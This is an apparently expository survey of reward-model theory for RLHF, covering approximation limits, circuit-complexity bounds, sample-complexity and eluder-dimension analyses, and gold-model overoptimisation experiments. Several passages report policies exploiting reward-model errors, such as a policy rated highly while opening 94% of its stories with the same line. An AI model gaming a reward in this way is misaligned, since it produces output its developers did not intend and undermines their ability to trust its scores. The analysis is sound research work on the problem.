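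The approximation theorem does not guarantee this kind of accuracy, however, because it bounds only an average error. Without positional encodings, the theorem's construction assigns 0 to every grid point where two tokens coincide, regardless of the value of f there. These points fill a negligible share of the volume when δ is small, but almost every real text repeats a token. Positional encodings remove this gap, but the guarantee still covers only an average. If a reward model is exact except on one response in a million, which it scores 10 points too high, its mean absolute error is only 0.00001, but RLHF can train the policy to produce that response often.

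The architecture sets only an upper limit on the class, and training restricts it further. A single pass over the data, starting from pretrained weights, is unlikely to produce a lookup table of arbitrary values. The small head in *OR Else* fitted its training pairs poorly even after three passes.

### Rewards that take many steps to compute

A transformer uses the same number of layers however long the text is. That can be too few to compute a reward that takes many steps, each depending on the one before.

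Circuit complexity makes this precise by comparing the transformer to a network of logic gates, whose depth is the longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates at most polynomial in the input length n. The gates may take any number of inputs and compute AND, OR, NOT or majority. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2023 result by Merrill and Sabharwal that one pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its numbers have on the order of log n bits. The same limit holds for any constant number of passes. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that circuits suit transformers because both compute in a fixed number of parallel stages.

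Suppose a prompt lists n shuffles of five objects and asks for their combined effect. Each shuffle comes from A₅, the group of 60 permutations that an even number of swaps can produce. The obvious method is to apply the shuffles in order, updating the result after each one. This problem is as hard as any in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with two-input gates. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, the class of problems that polynomial-size threshold circuits of constant depth can solve. If they are right, no such circuits solve the shuffle problem at every length.

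As of early December 2026, nobody has proved that the two classes differ, though proofs of such separations now seem less remote than they did. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a burst of lower bounds that AI systems proved in November. One is a bound on matrix multiplication that Aaronson had not expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

Suppose the response states a combined shuffle, and the true reward is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a fixed-depth reward model always scored these responses correctly, we could solve the problem by scoring all 60 possible answers and choosing the one with reward 1. Sixty passes is a constant number, so the whole procedure would stay within TC⁰. Therefore, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no fixed-depth reward model represents this reward at every length.

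The failure would extend beyond a few unusual prompts. A result by Miles and Viola (2013) on random lists of shuffles, which He and colleagues use, implies that as n grows, no procedure with a constant number of passes does noticeably better than guessing, which succeeds one time in 60. This result must rest on the same unproved separation. The reward model would therefore fail even if its error were measured on average, provided that right and wrong answers are both common.

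How much the circuit limit affects judging a long proof's correctness depends on how much the proof writes out. If the response to the shuffling problem gives the result after every shuffle, a model can check all the steps at the same time, since each involves only one shuffle and two neighbouring results. A model can also check a formal proof this way if each line cites the earlier lines and the rule that justify it. But if a proof replaces fifty dependent steps with "a routine calculation gives", the model has to work out those steps itself. The limit therefore matters most for rewards on answers given without steps and on proofs with long gaps.

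The limit also concerns a fixed network and inputs of growing length. For any maximum length, the inputs form a finite set, and a large enough network can handle all of them. Kolaitis and Sengupta treat the length as unbounded but note that real models have a fixed maximum, such as 256,000 tokens. In experiments, the usable length depends on depth. He et al. trained small transformers, most with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 group elements. When the models did not write out intermediate steps, accuracy held up to a certain length and then collapsed, and that length was greater for models with more layers.

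*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites lower bounds for multi-layer transformers that do not depend on an unproved separation. These bounds depend on the number of attention heads, the vector length and the numerical precision. The paper's claim that transformers cannot compute parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones) at any scale is less secure. It relies on a proof by Hahn (2020) that assumes either hard attention, in which each head reads only the highest-scoring position, or smooth activations. The circuit argument does not rule out computing parity, because parity is in TC⁰.

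### Reward models that reason before scoring

A reward model can also write out an assessment before it gives a score, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so an assessment of T tokens allows T passes in sequence. The effect of this reasoning on the class is well established for transformers in general. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of reasoning steps, as a function of input length, strictly enlarges the set of problems that transformers can decide. Two reward models with the same architecture therefore have different classes if one is allowed to write a longer assessment.

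The content of the reasoning matters as well as its length. He and colleagues trained small transformers that solved the group problems at every length when they wrote out the running result, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased it. Models trained to write fewer steps than the list had elements did not solve the task. Filler tokens cannot replace the reasoning, because a procedure that ignores the content of the chain still amounts to a constant number of passes. On the MATH-500 and AIME mathematics problems, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points.

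These models were answering questions, but the theory should carry over to scoring responses, because judging whether a response is correct is also a decision about a text. This is at least consistent with the benchmark on which Li and colleagues' backbone did better with a written judgment than with a linear head. However, developers usually sample the written reasoning at random, so the same response can receive different scores. Asking whether r* is in the class then requires a convention, such as taking the mean score over many samples.

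Reasoning gives a model more computation but does not increase how much it can memorise. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* finds that memorising N texts takes the same order of parameters with or without a chain of thought. Writing an assessment can help a model check a calculation, but it cannot supply an arbitrary fact about annotators' tastes that is not in the weights.

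A model may also fail to learn what its architecture could compute with reasoning. With hand-set weights, a chain-of-thought transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer. But *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) reports a theorem by Kraus and colleagues that, under standard positional encodings and a finite alphabet, every function such a transformer can learn from shorter inputs and apply correctly to longer ones is in TC⁰. If checking a kind of proof is outside TC⁰, then within the theorem's model of learning, a reward model that learned from short examples will fail at infinitely many longer lengths, even though some setting of its weights would succeed.

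### A neural realizability assumption, read literally

Papers that assume realizability for neural networks do not always mean that r* is in the class of the network they train. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, state an assumption called "Neural Realizability of r". They study a general setting in which an agent takes a sequence of actions, each with its own reward, and people compare whole sequences. The assumption requires the reward to have the form

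r(φ) = h₀(φ) + ∫ 1{φ·μ > 0} φ·ν(μ) p(μ) dμ,

where no entry of ν(μ) is larger than K/√d in absolute value. (The paper writes R for K.)

φ is a known vector of d features that describes a situation and an action. The formula describes a two-layer network with infinitely many hidden units. Each unit starts with a weight vector μ drawn at random from the density p and is active when φ·μ > 0, which makes the indicator 1{·} equal 1. The function h₀ is the network before training, and ν(μ) represents how far training has moved each unit's weights. The assumption is therefore that such a network can represent the true reward while its weights stay close to their starting values. It does not cover transformers, whose features change during training.

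The bound K limits how fast the reward can change. Suppose feature vectors have length 1 and the initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Leaving h₀ aside, the rewards of two feature vectors separated by a small angle θ (in radians) can differ by at most about 0.82Kθ. If a correct proof and a copy with one wrong sign have feature vectors 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees) apart but rewards that differ by 1, K must be at least about 122. If the reward jumps between feature vectors that are arbitrarily close, no finite K is enough.

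Without the bound, the assumption would rule out almost nothing. If one feature is constant and K may be any number, functions of this form can approximate every continuous function of the features. (With no constant feature, doubling φ must also double the reward.) The assumption therefore restricts the reward mainly through K. The guarantee of Du and colleagues contains a factor like the slope γ in the linear theory, which makes the number of comparisons the guarantee requires grow exponentially with K.

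The network they train has a finite number m of hidden units, so it can only approximate a reward of this form. Du and colleagues therefore call their reward training "biased" and include an approximation error in the guarantee. This error scales as m^(−1/16), so halving it requires a network 65,536 times as wide. A wider network also makes the slope factor smaller, which raises the number of comparisons again. In this paper, neural realizability is a regularity condition that makes the approximation error shrink with width.

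The experiments in the same paper use the linear version of the algorithm in a small environment with 22 states and 5 actions. Each of the 110 state-action pairs has its own indicator feature, so every possible reward is linear in the features. Realizability therefore holds trivially, but this requires one weight for every input the model will ever score.

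## What does a larger reward class cost in data?

A reward class with a separate weight for every input is guaranteed to contain the true reward r*, but comparing two responses then gives no information about any others. A smaller class generalises better but is more likely to exclude r*. The extra data needed for a larger class enters the likelihood bound through log|R|, the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. For a neural network, we can calculate an upper limit on log|R|.

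### Counting every setting of the weights

An 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights has 1.28 × 10^11 bits of weights, so it can compute at most 2^(1.28 × 10^11) functions. Multiplying the exponent by log 2 ≈ 0.693 gives log|R| ≤ 8.9 × 10^10 nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. Requiring 95% confidence adds log(1/δ) ≈ 3, which is negligible.

As before, the smallest slope of the logistic curve converts errors in probability into errors in reward. In their paper on greedy sampling, Wu and colleagues use the round figure 1/(2e) ≈ 0.18 for this slope, which multiplies squared errors by at most (2e)² ≈ 30. Applied to their bound of log(|R|/δ) on the sum of squared errors in probability, this gives

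average squared error in reward differences ≤ (2e)² log(|R|/δ) / n ≈ 2.6 × 10^12 / n.

Their Lemma 5 has 2e where this step gives (2e)², so the constant is 5.4 times too small. The error carries over to their later results for the Bradley–Terry model but does not change the 1/n rate.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the true and fitted differences both lie between −1 and 1, so the squared error cannot exceed 4. The bound drops below 4 only when n, the number of comparisons, exceeds e² × 8.9 × 10^10, or about 7 × 10^11. With fewer comparisons, the bound does not exclude a reward model that ranks every pair backwards. A model that gives all responses the same score has a squared error of at most 1, and guaranteeing an error below 1 takes four times as many comparisons. The derivation in the first section has 2 log(|R|/δ) on the right instead of log(|R|/δ), which roughly doubles both comparison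 counts.

A guarantee for the policy requires even more data. If the data come from the reference policy and the KL penalty is 1, Wu and colleagues' theorem, with the corrected constant, requires more than 10^15 comparisons to guarantee a policy within 0.01 of the best. Their guarantee for online learning also multiplies log|R| by the eluder dimension, a separate measure of how rich the class is.

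### Functions that are nearly the same

No developer collects close to 7 × 10^11 comparisons, and reward models work reasonably well with far fewer, so this figure must greatly overstate the number needed. One reason is that it is based on counting every setting of the weights as a different function, even when two settings produce the same output. Reordering the hidden units in a layer, for example, changes the weights but not the output. These reorderings explain very little of the overstatement, however. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 hidden units each, and all their reorderings account for only about 4 million of the 89 billion nats.

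Far more settings give almost identical functions. The covering number, which replaces |R| for an infinite class, allows for this. It is the smallest number of functions needed to have one within distance τ of every member of the class. Suppose a linear head on a frozen backbone has 4,096 features, and the bounds on weights and features keep every reward within an interval of length 1. At τ = 0.001, the logarithm of the covering number is at most about 28,000, and the likelihood bound becomes informative at around 210,000 comparisons. By this measure, making the backbone trainable raises the data requirement by a factor of about three million.

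Covering numbers help much less with deep networks. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, use a bound for fully connected networks of depth D and width W whose weights lie between −1 and 1. Each weight contributes about

log( 2^(D+5) (D+1) W^D / τ )

nats to the logarithm of the covering number. With 32 layers of width 4,096 and τ = 0.00001, this is about 307 nats per weight, whereas a 16-bit weight contributes only 11 to the plain count. The bound is so large because it allows for a small change in an early layer to grow at every later one. Real networks are probably much less sensitive, but then the proof has to use some property of the trained weights that limits the growth.

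Another refinement uses the fact that training starts from a pretrained model. The likelihood argument divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among all candidates, but the shares can be unequal if we fix them before seeing the data. We can give larger shares to functions with short descriptions as changes to the pretrained model. If the fitted model takes k bits to describe this way, 0.693k replaces log|R| in the bound. With 100,000 comparisons, the bound is informative if the description takes at most about 2.4 kilobytes. A LoRA update with 10 million 16-bit numbers takes 20 megabytes, so it would have to compress about 8,000-fold. This refinement still requires realizability, since r* must be among the candidates.

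### Measures that do not count weights

Norm-based bounds depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove one without assuming realizability. They state outright that the human reward is generally outside the class, and they compare the fitted model with the best-in-class reward. If the model is used on the same distribution as its training data, their bound on the excess loss is

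4 ℜₙ + C √( 2 log(2/δ) / n ),

where C is the largest possible loss on one comparison. The Rademacher complexity ℜₙ measures how well functions in the class can match random labels. To calculate it, we assign +1 or −1 to each of the n comparisons by coin flips, find the function whose reward differences correlate best with these signs, and average the correlation over many sets of flips.

For a linear head with the same bounds as before, ℜₙ is at most 1/√n, regardless of the number of features. With 100,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the excess loss is then at most 0.024. A model that gives every response the same score can have an excess loss of up to 0.111 over r*, so this bound, unlike the covering bound, is informative at this sample size. But it falls only as 1/√n, so a bound that falls as 1/n would be tighter with enough data.

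Ackermann and colleagues note that ℜₙ tends to zero for parametric models with bounded norm, including deep networks, but how quickly it shrinks depends on the norm. Norm-based bounds for deep networks typically contain the product of the layers' norms. If each of 32 layers can double the length of a vector, the product is about 4 × 10^9, and the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of this product.

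Theory for very wide networks uses an effective dimension. When a network is wide enough and its weights stay close to their starting values, its output is approximately linear in the weights. The features are then the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, and there are as many of them as weights. Most combinations of these features hardly vary across the data, though, so the fit depends mainly on a few. If μ₁, μ₂, … are the eigenvalues of the n × n matrix of inner products between the comparisons' feature differences, the effective dimension is

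μ₁/(μ₁ + λ) + μ₂/(μ₂ + λ) + …,

where λ > 0 sets the strength of a penalty on large weight changes. A direction with μ much larger than λ counts almost fully, and one with μ much smaller counts for almost nothing.

The effective dimension depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall. Suppose there are 100,000 comparisons and λ = 1. If the j-th eigenvalue is 100,000/j², the effective dimension is about 500, even if the network has billions of weights. If the feature differences are instead at right angles to each other and have length 1, every eigenvalue is 1 and the effective dimension is 50,000, half the number of comparisons. A model could not generalize from such data, because each comparison would give no information about the others.

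A small effective dimension is good evidence of low estimation error only if the features stay nearly fixed, because it describes the linear class around the starting weights. The neural realizability assumption of Du and colleagues applies to the same kind of class. Reward models that gain accuracy from training the backbone have moved away from the starting features, and a guarantee based on those features requires r* to be close to the original linear class. As with the linear head, the lower data requirement depends on a stronger assumption about the reward.

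### Assuming smoothness instead of membership

Luo and colleagues assume that r* is smooth, rather than that it belongs to a fixed class, and let the network grow with the amount of data. The prompt is a point in the d-dimensional cube [0,1]^d, and the set of responses is fixed and finite. The parameter β measures smoothness and is unrelated to the KL penalty. For β = 2, each response's reward, as a function of the prompt, has bounded derivatives up to second order.

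Let l(r) be the expected log-likelihood of one comparison under reward r, and l̂(r) its average over the data. The proof begins by splitting the fitted model's excess risk:

l(r*) − l(r̂) ≤ 2 × [ largest gap between l and l̂ in the class ] + [ l(r*) − best l in the class ].

The first term bounds the estimation error and the second is the approximation error. To bound the estimation error, Luo and colleagues choose a finite set of anchor functions such that every network in the class is within 1/n of at least one anchor. Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap at a single anchor, a union bound extends this limit to all the anchors, and moving from an anchor to a nearby network changes the likelihood only slightly. For networks of fixed width, the resulting bound is proportional to depth divided by √n, up to logarithmic factors.

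The approximation error moves in the other direction. Multiplying the depth by m reduces its bound by a factor of about m^(2β/d). For β = 2 and d = 10, doubling the depth therefore cuts the approximation bound by only 24% while doubling the estimation bound. The two balance when depth grows roughly as n^(d/(2d+4β)), and the squared error in rewards then falls as

n^(−β/(d+2β)),

again up to logarithmic factors. This step also requires the data to compare the responses often enough that every reward can be traced through a chain of comparisons to every other.

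For β = 2 and d = 10, the exponent is −1/7, so halving the bound takes 2^7 = 128 times as many comparisons. For d = 4,096, as in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it takes 2^2050 times as many, which is more than any dataset could provide.

Sun and colleagues prove a similar rate for small networks on a fixed embedding with d dimensions. Their bound on a version of the KL divergence between true and predicted preferences falls as n^(−(1+α)β/((1+α)β+d)), where α is a second regularity constant. When α = 1, the exponent is twice Luo and colleagues'. The table shows the factor by which the data must grow to halve each bound when β = 2, ignoring logarithms.

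| Dimension d | Luo and colleagues | Sun and colleagues, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 128 | 11 |
| 20 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 100 | 4.5 × 10^15 | 6.7 × 10^7 |
| 4,096 | 2^2050 | 2^1025 |

The faster rate does not help at the dimensions of real embeddings. Sun and colleagues also allow the optimiser to stop slightly short of the best fit, whereas Luo and colleagues assume it finds the exact maximum of the likelihood.

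The logarithms matter at realistic sample sizes. Luo and colleagues' bound contains (log n)², and for d = 10 and β = 2, (log n)² · n^(−1/7) rises until n reaches about 1.2 million. The bound also contains d^(⌊β⌋+1), which is 1,000 for d = 10 but 7 × 10^10 for d = 4,096. Even if the data compare all pairs equally often, the bound grows roughly as the number of responses to the power 1.5, and a language model can give an astronomical number of responses. The theorem makes most sense as a guide to language models if we treat the prompt and response together as one embedding, as Sun and colleagues do.

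These upper bounds show how much data is enough, not how much is necessary. But tighter proofs could not remove the slow rate entirely, because every method's rate worsens with the dimension d if all we know about a function is that it has two bounded derivatives. In high dimensions, the function's values at the sampled points barely constrain it elsewhere.

### If preferences depend on few dimensions

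The rates are much faster if the embeddings lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the surrounding space. In similar results for ordinary regression, the surface's dimension replaces the full dimension d in the exponent. With an intrinsic dimension of 20, halving Luo and colleagues' bound would require 4,096 times as much data instead of 2^2050 times. The large factor in front may still depend on the full dimension.

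The same would be true if the embeddings filled the whole space but the reward depended on only 20 smooth functions of them, such as how correct, clear or polite a response is, and the network could find these functions. This is a substantive assumption about people's preferences, and it would play much of the role that realizability plays in other theorems. It is easier to believe than exact membership in a class because it requires only that most of the variation between embeddings be irrelevant to annotators, not that any particular network reproduce r*.

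If training pushes the policy towards responses off the low-dimensional surface where the data lies, the rate does not apply to those responses.

Luo and colleagues also bound the regret of always choosing the response with the highest fitted reward. Without further assumptions, their bound is proportional to the cube root of the squared error in rewards. Halving the bound therefore requires an eightfold reduction in squared error. For d = 10 and β = 2, that takes 128³, or about 2 million, times as many comparisons. The exponent increases if annotators rarely find the best response and an alternative nearly equal. As these near-ties disappear, the bound becomes proportional to the squared error itself, and 128 times as many comparisons are enough to halve it.

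### An experiment with a known smooth reward

To test the trade-off, Luo and colleagues simulated prompts with ten coordinates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each with two possible responses. The first response had reward 2 sin(4 w · φ(s)), where φ(s) takes the sine of each coordinate of the prompt s and w is a random weight vector. The second had the negative of that reward. They trained networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13 on 16,384 comparisons, and repeated each configuration 50 times.

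Regret fell as the networks became wider and deeper, then rose for the largest ones. This happened with both Bradley–Terry labels and Gaussian noise, and also for two more complicated reward functions. A broad range of intermediate sizes had nearly the lowest regret. None of these piecewise linear networks could represent the reward exactly, yet many learned it well enough to choose the better response. In a separate test at a fixed size, regret rose as the researchers replaced more of the preference probabilities with values between 0.4 and 0.6.

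The experiment supports the qualitative picture more than it supports the theorem. For d = 10, β = 2 and 16,384 comparisons, the network prescribed by the theorem is over a million units wide and about 48,000 layers deep. The experiment's networks were all far smaller, and regret had already risen in the largest. They started from random weights, whereas a pretrained reward model starts with features learned from trillions of words, so there is no strong reason to expect its regret to rise at the same point, or at all.

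### Real reward models with a known reward

Measuring a reward model's error directly requires a known r*, which human preferences do not supply. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced a substitute, a large "gold" reward model that labels the comparisons used to train smaller proxy models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) summarise the main result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*: as a policy moves away from the reference policy to raise the proxy's score, the gold reward first increases with the square root of the KL divergence, then stalls or declines. Gao and colleagues described how this curve depends on the reward model's size but found no equally clean rule for the amount of data.

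Later studies usually keep the gold model larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) pairs a gold model of 7 billion parameters with proxies of 70 and 160 million, and gives this difference as a reason to use the gold model in place of human judgment. Ackermann and colleagues argue similarly that a small model imitating a large one resembles a large model imitating human judgment. The analogy is reasonable, but the size difference doesn't establish how far r* is from the class. A 7-billion-parameter model may have learned a reward that a much smaller one can closely approximate.

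Proxy accuracy does not settle the matter either, because noise in the labels also lowers it. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) used 13-billion-parameter gold models to sample labels from the Bradley–Terry model. Its 7-billion-parameter proxies reached validation accuracies of 69% on dialogue and 76% on summaries, but most of their errors could come from label noise. When Aouad and colleagues sampled labels in the same way, 33.6% of them contradicted the gold model's own ranking, so even the gold model would have been only 66.4% accurate on those labels.

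### More data for proxies of fixed size

Aouad and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on the amount of data. Their gold model is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and a scalar head. They trained all of each proxy's weights for one pass over M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then used each proxy to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each new prompt, and recorded the largest gain in gold reward at any number of candidates.

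For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a + b√(log M) fitted the peak gain best, with R² = 0.992. A function linear in log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while functions linear in √M and M fitted worse, at 0.803 and 0.571. The √(log M) form also fitted best for the larger proxies, but with noisy labels it and the log M form fitted almost equally well.

Counting weights badly overestimates the data these models need. For 0.6 billion 16-bit weights, the likelihood bound based on that count becomes informative only at about 5 × 10^10 comparisons, but the proxies already improved steadily with a few hundred thousand or fewer.

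The square-root-logarithmic curve comes from a simple model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed reward. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy can do no better than choose the best relevant one. The highest of m independent normal values exceeds the mean by at most √(2 log m) standard deviations, so the gain grows no faster than about √(log M). The model doesn't restrict which rewards a learner can represent, so slow improvement with more data is not evidence of approximation error.

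The good fit also does not show that approximation error is absent. Approximation error could make the gain level off below what the gold model itself would achieve, but none of the four fitted functions has a ceiling. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises from 2.5 to 3.6, and rising by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A curve approaching a ceiling could look very similar to √(log M) over the range tested.

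### Larger proxies on the same data

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied the size of the reward model instead. They trained a gold model with 32 billion parameters on about 21,000 pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes, then used it to label about 21,800 pairs for training proxies with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All the models are from the Qwen3 family. Each model takes two stories and outputs which is better, so it represents preferences directly and need not correspond to any scalar reward.

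Larger proxies generally trained better policies. The study rated policies by Elo, with the gold model as the judge. Among proxies that gave only a verdict, each doubling in size was associated with a gain of 136 points, a lead that corresponds to winning about 69% of comparisons. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average rating of its best five checkpoints rose from 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter proxy to 1,513 with 8 billion and 1,630 with 14 billion. Proxies that reasoned before the verdict gained 116 points per doubling, but less regularly, and the 8-billion-parameter proxy beat the 14-billion-parameter one by 51 points.

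The largest proxy trained better policies than the smallest with the same 21,800 pairs, although it should have needed about 23 times as much data if the number of weights determined estimation error. A smaller approximation error could explain this, but larger models also have better pretrained features, which could let them learn more from the same data. The experiment used only one amount of data, so it cannot distinguish these explanations. The gold model's preferences may also be unusually easy for the proxies to imitate because they all belong to the same model family.

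Agreement with the gold model on a fixed set of stories poorly predicted how good a policy a proxy would train. In one comparison, a 4-billion-parameter proxy agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. An approximation error averaged over existing stories can therefore miss errors on the stories a policy learns to write.

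Gold models could provide a more direct measurement. If they generate labels from the Bradley–Terry model, the lowest possible log loss is known exactly. Researchers could train proxies of several sizes on increasing amounts of data and measure how far each one's loss stays above this minimum. The gap that remains as data grow would estimate the approximation error plus any error from the optimiser failing to find the best weights. Aouad and colleagues' noisy-label experiment has most of what this requires, but it fits the gold reward of selected responses rather than log loss.

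Even this would measure only how well small networks imitate a larger one. A gold model is a neural network, so a class with the same architecture and size contains its reward by construction. The class is not guaranteed to contain a reward that matches human preferences, and the gold models imitated those preferences imperfectly. Raychev and colleagues' gold model agreed with 79% of the Reddit rankings it had not seen. It also gave high ratings to a policy that began 94% of its stories with the same line.

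## What is the eluder dimension, and how large is it for neural networks?

The sample sizes in the previous section apply when the comparisons come from a fixed source. In online RLHF, the learner keeps choosing new responses for annotators to judge. A small average error on past responses does not guarantee a small error on the next one, because the learner may have chosen it for being unlike the others.

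Suppose exactly one of a million responses has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. The reward class contains a million functions, so log|R| is only 13.8. On random responses, a model that always predicts 0 is wrong once in a million times. But finding the good response takes about 500,000 labels on average, because each 0 eliminates only one candidate. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) uses a continuous version of this example, in which no learner can avoid the worst possible regret, and introduces the eluder dimension to measure this kind of difficulty.

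### Sequences of surprises

Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use a variant from Foster and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*. It is never larger than the original. Fix the true reward r* and a scale ε. An eluder sequence is a list of inputs x₁, …, x_m, each paired with a function r_i from the class, such that for every i

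|r_i(x_i) − r*(x_i)| > ε  and  Σ_{j<i} ( r_i(x_j) − r*(x_j) )² ≤ ε².

Each r_i almost matches r* on all the inputs before x_i but is wrong by more than ε at x_i. A learner who knows the earlier rewards to this accuracy cannot rule out r_i, so its prediction at x_i can still be wrong by more than ε. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest such sequence, taken over every r* in the class and every scale of at least ε. Realizability is part of the definition, since r* has to come from the class. An input is a prompt with one response, or a prompt with two responses if we work with reward differences. The name comes from Russo and Van Roy, who imagined an "eluder" picking inputs to keep the learner ignorant for as long as possible.

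For example, suppose a reward has a single weight, r(x) = wx, with w and x between −1 and 1, and that the true weight is 0 and ε = 0.1. The eluder begins with an input just over 0.1, where w = 1 gives an error just over ε. Each later input has to exceed the square root of the sum of the squares of the earlier inputs. The inputs can be just over 0.1, 0.1, 0.14, 0.2, 0.28, 0.4, 0.57 and 0.8. A ninth would have to exceed 1.13, which is out of range. One unknown weight thus allows eight surprises, because each larger input magnifies the remaining uncertainty about w. If the eluder had started with x = 1, the sequence would have ended there. Making ε ten times smaller adds six or seven inputs, which is why logarithms of 1/ε appear in bounds on the dimension.

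With noisy labels the learner can be surprised more often. Suppose it keeps every function whose squared distance from the best fit, summed over past inputs, is at most β. Russo and Van Roy prove that two of the remaining functions can differ by more than ε on the chosen input at most

(4β/ε² + 1) × (eluder dimension at scale ε)

times, whatever inputs the learner chooses. The proof counts groups of past inputs. If a group would normally settle the reward at the new input to within ε, but two remaining functions still differ there by more than ε, then those functions must also differ within the group, by more than ε² in total squared distance. Their total squared distance over all past inputs is at most 4β, so there are fewer than 4β/ε² separate groups of this kind. In a long enough list of surprises, however, some input must have more such groups than that.

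For a finite class, β is proportional to log|R|, so the bound scales with the product of the two measures of richness, log|R| and the eluder dimension. With a million candidate rewards, labels between 0 and 1, 95% confidence and ε = 0.1, the bound allows about 14,000 surprises per unit of eluder dimension.

### A class that is easy to learn but has a large dimension

Suppose n responses are ordered by length, and the reward is 1 from some cut-off upwards and 0 below it. The class has n + 1 functions, including one that is 0 everywhere, which we take to be the truth. For n = 4, the functions are:

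| Reward function | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut-off at 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut-off at 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut-off at 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The eluder presents the responses from shortest to longest. After responses 1 and 2 have both scored 0, a cut-off at 3 still fits those scores but wrongly predicts a 1 for response 3. The same happens at every step, so the eluder dimension is n.

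Yet this class is easy to learn. A thousand random labels typically narrow the cut-off to a range containing about 0.2% of the responses, however large n is. A learner who chooses which responses to label can find the cut-off among a million responses with 20 labels, by repeated halving. The eluder dimension describes the worst order of inputs, which a learner need not follow. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that several papers have found guarantees based on the eluder dimension too loose for this kind of reason.

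The star number distinguishes the cut-off class from the search for one good response. Its definition is the same as the eluder dimension's, except that r_i must almost match r* on all the other inputs in the list, including the later ones, so it never exceeds the eluder dimension. For cut-offs it is at most 2, because moving the cut-off past one response also changes the reward of every response in between. With one good response in a million, it is 999,999, because each candidate can differ from r* on one response in the list and match it on the rest.

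For rewards with only two values, Li and colleagues show that a large eluder dimension always comes from one of these two patterns. The proof checks, for each pair i < k in an eluder sequence, whether r_i matches r* at the later input x_k. By Ramsey's theorem, a long enough sequence contains a subset of any given size in which either every pair matches or no pair does. The subset is a star if every pair matches, and behaves like a set of cut-offs if none do. The guarantee is weak, since an eluder dimension of a million implies only a pattern of size 10. The argument also does not directly apply to rewards with many values, which is what reward models produce.

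### Linear rewards and the slope of the link

For rewards that are linear in d features, the eluder dimension is about d, up to a logarithmic factor. If a new response's feature vector is a combination of earlier ones with moderate coefficients, the earlier rewards nearly determine the new one. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) gives an explicit upper bound, which is about 56 per feature, or 227,000 for 4,096 features, when ε = 0.01 and the bounds on the lengths of the weight and feature vectors multiply to 1. A matching lower bound shows that the logarithmic factor is necessary.

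*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) lists bounds on the eluder dimension for linear, quadratic and generalized linear functions, the classes theorists commonly consider. Quadratic functions could represent the reward of the person who values only a correct answer in Portuguese, since that reward is a product of two features. The bound for quadratic functions grows with the square of the number of features.

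A generalized linear model passes a linear score through an increasing function called the link, which is the logistic curve for preference probabilities. The known upper bound on its eluder dimension is larger than the bound for linear models by a factor of about ρ², where ρ is the link's steepest slope divided by its shallowest over the permitted range of scores. Where the curve is nearly flat, a learner with badly wrong weights can still match every earlier probability, and the error shows up when a later input falls on the steep part. ρ² is only 1.6 if reward differences lie between −1 and 1, but about 200 if they lie between −4 and 4, which allows preferences of up to 98%.

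Li and colleagues left open whether the factor ρ² is necessary. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, prove that some factor of this kind is unavoidable if errors are measured by expected excess log loss, which is how much worse a candidate's predictions are than the true model's. For the logistic link, the dimension can grow exponentially with S, the largest permitted score. But the constants in this lower bound are small. With 4,096 features and S = 20, the bound is about 71, well below the number of features. It establishes how the dimension grows in the limit, but it doesn't imply that the dimension is large at the log-odds that annotators produce.

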